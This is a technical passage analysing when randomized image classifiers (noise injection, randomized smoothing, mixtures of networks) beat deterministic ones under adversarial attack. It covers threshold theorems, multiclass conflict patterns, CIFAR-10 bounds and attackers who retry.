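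The one-dimensional threshold example is of this kind, and the formula explains its apparent gain at a large budget. With a budget of 1.2, the noise raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 0.213. All of the gain comes from draws that put the threshold low enough. A deterministic classifier with its threshold at −0.8 would get both points right under every allowed attack. Both points have the label 1, which makes that comparison a little unfair. If we add mirror-image points of class 0, the noisy classifier's accuracy stays at 0.213, while a deterministic classifier that always answers 1 is right half the time.

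### Replacing the random answer with a threshold

With two classes, one number describes a randomized classifier's behavior on an input, namely the probability $\mathbf{h}(x)$ that it outputs 1. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier $h^\alpha$ outputs 1 if $\mathbf{h}(x) > \alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

$$R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}) \ge \int_0^1 R_\epsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha \ge \inf_\alpha R_\epsilon(h^\alpha).$$

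For Gaussian noise the first inequality is an equality. The theorem follows almost directly from the case of nested regions. Suppose we draw $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and answer with $h^\alpha$. The answer is 1 whenever $\alpha$ falls below $\mathbf{h}(x)$, which happens with probability $\mathbf{h}(x)$. This mixture therefore has the same label probabilities as the original classifier, and so the same adversarial risk. Raising the threshold can only shrink the region labeled 1, so these regions are nested and the mixture's matching penny gap is zero. Its risk is then the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, and at least one of them has risk no higher than the average.

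The two-pixel network illustrates this for input noise. Suppose the data are the cat image (0.55, 0.45) and a dog image (0.45, 0.55), equally likely, with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 and a noise level of 0.05. The best attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.39 for the cat image and raises it to 0.61 for the dog image, so noise injection has a risk of 0.61. The deterministic alternatives are as follows.

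| Threshold on the probability of "cat" | Attacked cat | Attacked dog | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| Between 0.39 and 0.61 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| Above 0.61 | wrong | right | 0.5 |

The average of these risks, weighted by the width of each range, is 0.61, as the theorem implies. A threshold of 0.3 labels both clean images correctly and has a lower risk under attack than the noisy classifier. No classifier can have a risk under attack below 0.5, because the attacker can turn both images into the same uniform gray.

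With input noise, a threshold of one half gives ordinary randomized smoothing, and one half is the worst threshold in this example. The paper's conclusion that smoothing is at least as robust as noise injection therefore holds only if the designer can adjust the threshold.

For a random choice among $M$ networks, each threshold gives a weighted vote, and with equal weights there are only $M$ different votes to consider. For the two lines in the plane, one of the two votes outputs 1 if either line does, and the other outputs 1 only if both do. Each entry below is the loss under the best attack.

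| Point | Class | Probability | Equal mixture | 1 if either line says 1 | 1 only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial risk | | | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

Randomizing over the two lines lowered the risk from 1/3 to 1/4, but requiring them to agree lowers it to 0. No single step fools both lines at the bottom point, so the attacker can never get both to output 1 there. A deterministic combination therefore gains more than the mixture does from the weaknesses that produced the matching penny gap.

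### What the deterministic version costs

The classifier that requires both lines to agree has a wedge-shaped region, so it isn't a straight-line classifier. The theorem guarantees that a deterministic classifier exists, but not that it belongs to the original family. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomizing over finitely many members doesn't help if the family contains the union and the intersection of any two members' regions. The set of all possible classifiers has this property, but the set of straight-line classifiers doesn't. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have it either, although a network about twice the size can run two of them side by side and combine their outputs.

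Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values, so a program has to estimate $\mathbf{h}(x)$ by sampling. If the true probability is near one half and differs from the threshold by 0.05, it takes about 400 passes through the network to put the estimate on the correct side with roughly 98% confidence, while single-draw prediction takes one. A designer with limited computing power could reasonably prefer the single draw even though a better deterministic classifier exists.

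Choosing the threshold is also difficult because the best value depends on the data and the budget, so the designer has to measure robustness at several thresholds. The perturbation that pushes $\mathbf{h}(x')$ furthest in the wrong direction is the strongest one against both the random classifier and the deterministic classifier at every threshold. If the attack used in the measurements fails to find it, the designer will overestimate the robustness of both classifiers.

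### Why some theorems favor randomness

Earlier theorems appear to contradict the threshold result. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues treated attack and defense as a game in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They showed that for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, the defender can find a second one, $h_2$, that does well against the best attack on $h_1$. Choosing randomly between the two with suitable probabilities gives a strictly lower risk than using $h_1$ alone.

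Their theorem assumes a different attacker, who incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the perturbation. The penalty applies to every attacked image, but the attacker gains an error only on draws that the perturbation fools. Suppose an error is worth 1 to the attacker and pushing an image across the boundary carries a penalty of 0.6. Against a deterministic classifier, the attack is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Against a randomized classifier, an attack that fools only half the draws is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average, so the attacker does better to leave the image alone. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget incurs no such penalty, so randomization loses this advantage.

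Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the classifier may randomize, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. A deterministic classifier might still reach the same risk. For two classes and a fixed budget, Pydi and Jog showed that deterministic classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the best possible risk, and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved that one of them attains it. These results allow practically any function as a classifier, so mixing networks of limited size might still help, as mixing did when only straight lines were available.

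### Three or more classes

The threshold argument works only when there is a single probability to compare with a threshold. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, study the game for any number of classes. They rewrite it as an optimal transport problem, the problem of moving probability from one place to another at the lowest cost. Its solution gives an optimal attack and an optimal classifier, which may have to output probabilities instead of a single class.

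Their three-point example shows why. It places one point from each of three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, all equally likely. The attacker's L2 budget is large enough to bring any two points together but not all three, which requires a side between about 1.73 and 2 times the budget. Wherever two points can meet, a deterministic classifier must pick one class and misclassify the other point. It can classify at most one of the three points correctly under attack, so its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can pick each of the two possible classes with probability 1/2 wherever two points can meet. It is then right half the time whatever the attacker does, so its risk is 1/2.

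Gnecco Heredia and colleagues check this against their formula. The randomized classifier is an equal mixture of six deterministic ones, one for each order of priority among the classes. At any point, the attacker can fool four of the six using a separate perturbation for each, but only three using a single perturbation. The gap is 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6. Subtracting it from the deterministic classifiers' average adversarial risk of 2/3 gives the mixture's risk, 1/2.

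Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found the same example independently. They show in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* that the advantage of randomizing disappears if one class has a probability of at least one half, since always protecting that class is then optimal. It also disappears if the attacker can bring all three points together. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes such a case, in which three points can meet at exactly one place. The paper's robust classifier gives each class a probability of 1/3 there, for a risk of 2/3, but always answering with the same class has that risk too. Moving one of the points slightly away cuts the best possible risk from 2/3 to 1/3.

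Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, ask which datasets allow randomness to help. For a finite set of data points, they say that two points conflict if they belong to different classes and lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. A deterministic classifier can protect only a set of points without conflicts, and the best one protects the set with the highest total probability. A randomized classifier classifies each point correctly under attack with some probability. These probabilities can add up to at most 1 over any group of mutually conflicting points that the attacker can move to the same location.

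When five points form a ring and each conflicts only with its two neighbors, a deterministic classifier can protect only two of them, for a risk of 3/5. A randomized classifier can classify each point correctly with probability 1/2 under attack, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

According to their main theorem, a set of points allows a gain, for some choice of probabilities, only if it contains at least one of these patterns:

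- a group of points that all conflict with each other but that the attacker can't bring together in one place, as in the triangle
- a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points in which each conflicts only with its neighbors
- the reverse of such a ring, in which each point conflicts with all the others except its neighbors

None of these can occur with two classes, because the classes would have to alternate around an odd ring. This gives another proof that two-class problems don't need randomness.

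The first pattern is also impossible under an L-infinity budget, which lets the attacker move each point anywhere in a box around it. If every two intervals in a finite set on a line overlap, then all of them share a point. Applying this to each coordinate shows that the same is true of boxes. The triangle example therefore can't occur under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and only the ring patterns remain.

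When the patterns occur, the gain can be large. Suppose $K$ points of different classes each lie on their own axis at a distance of 1 from the origin, and the attacker has an L2 budget of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The attacker can move any two of the points to the same location, but not any three. The best deterministic classifier has an accuracy of $1/K$ and the best randomized one at least 1/2, so the difference is at least 40 percentage points with ten classes and approaches 50 as $K$ grows. In the 2025 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that ring patterns allow differences just as large under L-infinity budgets. They also show that deciding whether the gain on a given dataset reaches a chosen size is computationally hard.

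### Conflicts in real image collections

If no two images conflict, a deterministic classifier can have zero adversarial risk, which randomness cannot lower. Dai and colleagues looked for conflicts in the full CIFAR-10 training set under L2 attacks. Their lower bound on the risk of any classifier is 0 at budgets of 1 and 2. This result also covers the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, because a change of that size has an L2 length of at most 1.74. Dai and colleagues expect little difference between the best deterministic and the best randomized classifier at the small budgets researchers use in practice.

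They also compared the limits with and without groups of three or more images. For three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), including the larger groups made no difference until the best possible loss exceeded 0.4. With all ten classes and a budget of 3, they found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the computed limit.

Real networks are far from these limits. The best provably robust CIFAR-10 network that Dai and colleagues list had an error of 0.6 at an L2 budget of 1 and 0.8 at a budget of 2, where the limit is 0. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from what networks can represent and learn. The calculation covers only training images, and a classifier could avoid all errors on those by memorizing them, which would be little evidence of how it would do on new images. The calculation also doesn't settle whether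 a mixture of imperfect networks beats the best imperfect network. That depends on the matching penny gap of the particular mixture, which has to be measured.

### Measuring the gap by freezing the noise

The seed experiments of Lucas and colleagues come close to measuring the expected matching penny gap, because resetting the seed before every prediction freezes the noise. If attacks are perfect, the formula for mixtures implies that the accuracy a defense loses by freezing its noise, averaged over possible seeds, exactly equals this gap.

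The loss from freezing the noise was close to zero for smoothing with enough noisy copies, and for the energy-based defense at all four perturbation sizes compared, so fresh randomness seems to contribute little to either defense. The result for smoothing surprised Lucas and colleagues, because an attacker who knows the frozen noise can tailor the perturbation to it. But smoothing loses its certificate when the noise is frozen, because the proof assumes that the attacker can't predict the noise.

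The gap appears to be 21 points based on DiffPure's drop from 88% to 67%, but the results with a few alternating noise patterns make that estimate doubtful. If the defense switches among $k$ equally likely patterns, the attacker can always target a single vulnerable pattern, so the risk can't fall below $1/k$ of the average risk for a single pattern. The table assumes that each pattern alone gives 67%.

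| Noise patterns | Highest accuracy possible under a perfect attack | Accuracy Lucas and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 83% |
| 3 | 89% | 88% |

The measured values almost reach the limit. They can be the true robustness only if there is hardly any image on which one perturbation fools two patterns at once. But any image that the defense gets wrong without an attack is likely to be wrong under several patterns, and it counts fully against the defense. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that PGD missed perturbations that work on more than one pattern. If it did, the real gap is smaller than 21 points.

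### Attackers who can try again

All the theorems so far count expected errors on a single attempt, which leaves out the persistent attacker described earlier. Lucas and colleagues call a randomized classifier's weakness to repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. This attacker sees only the predicted labels and doesn't have to improve the input between attempts. If a classifier labels an input correctly 90% of the time, the probability of at least one error in ten attempts is

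$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Reaching those odds takes 69 attempts if the classifier is 99% accurate on each one, and 693 if it is 99.9% accurate.

Voting helps on inputs that most draws get right. If each draw is right 90% of the time, a vote of five draws is wrong only 0.9% of the time, and it takes 81 attempts to reach an even chance of an error. Voting helps much less near the decision boundary. If each draw is right 55% of the time, a vote of 101 draws is still wrong about 16% of the time, and the probability of at least one error in ten attempts is about 0.82. Images near the boundary can explain why fresh noise remained a weakness in Lucas and colleagues' experiments even with 100 draws per vote.

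Repeated attacks also eliminate the randomized classifier's advantage in the multiclass case. In the triangle example, it withstands one attempt with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the best deterministic classifier. With two independent attempts, its probability falls to 1/4, while the deterministic classifier's stays at 1/3. In the version with ten classes, the randomized classifier does better against up to three attempts and worse against four or more.

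Expected error is the right measure when the total harm is the sum of the harms from individual predictions. Suppose someone alters a road sign, and a thousand cars pass it, each running the same randomized classifier with its own draw of noise. If the classifier misreads the sign on 10% of draws, it will misread it in about a hundred cars. A deterministic classifier that sees the same image in every car would misread it in all thousand cars or in none. The two classifiers could still have the same expected error when averaged over many altered signs.

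Some attackers need to succeed only once, as when a banned video gets past an upload filter and then spreads. The risk then depends on how many attempts the system allows. If a face recognition lock allows three attempts and is right 90% of the time on the attacked input, an attacker has a 27% chance of breaking in. An open web service may have no practical limit on attempts. It could store its answer for each image and repeat it, but an attacker could still get a new random draw by changing one pixel by a single color level.
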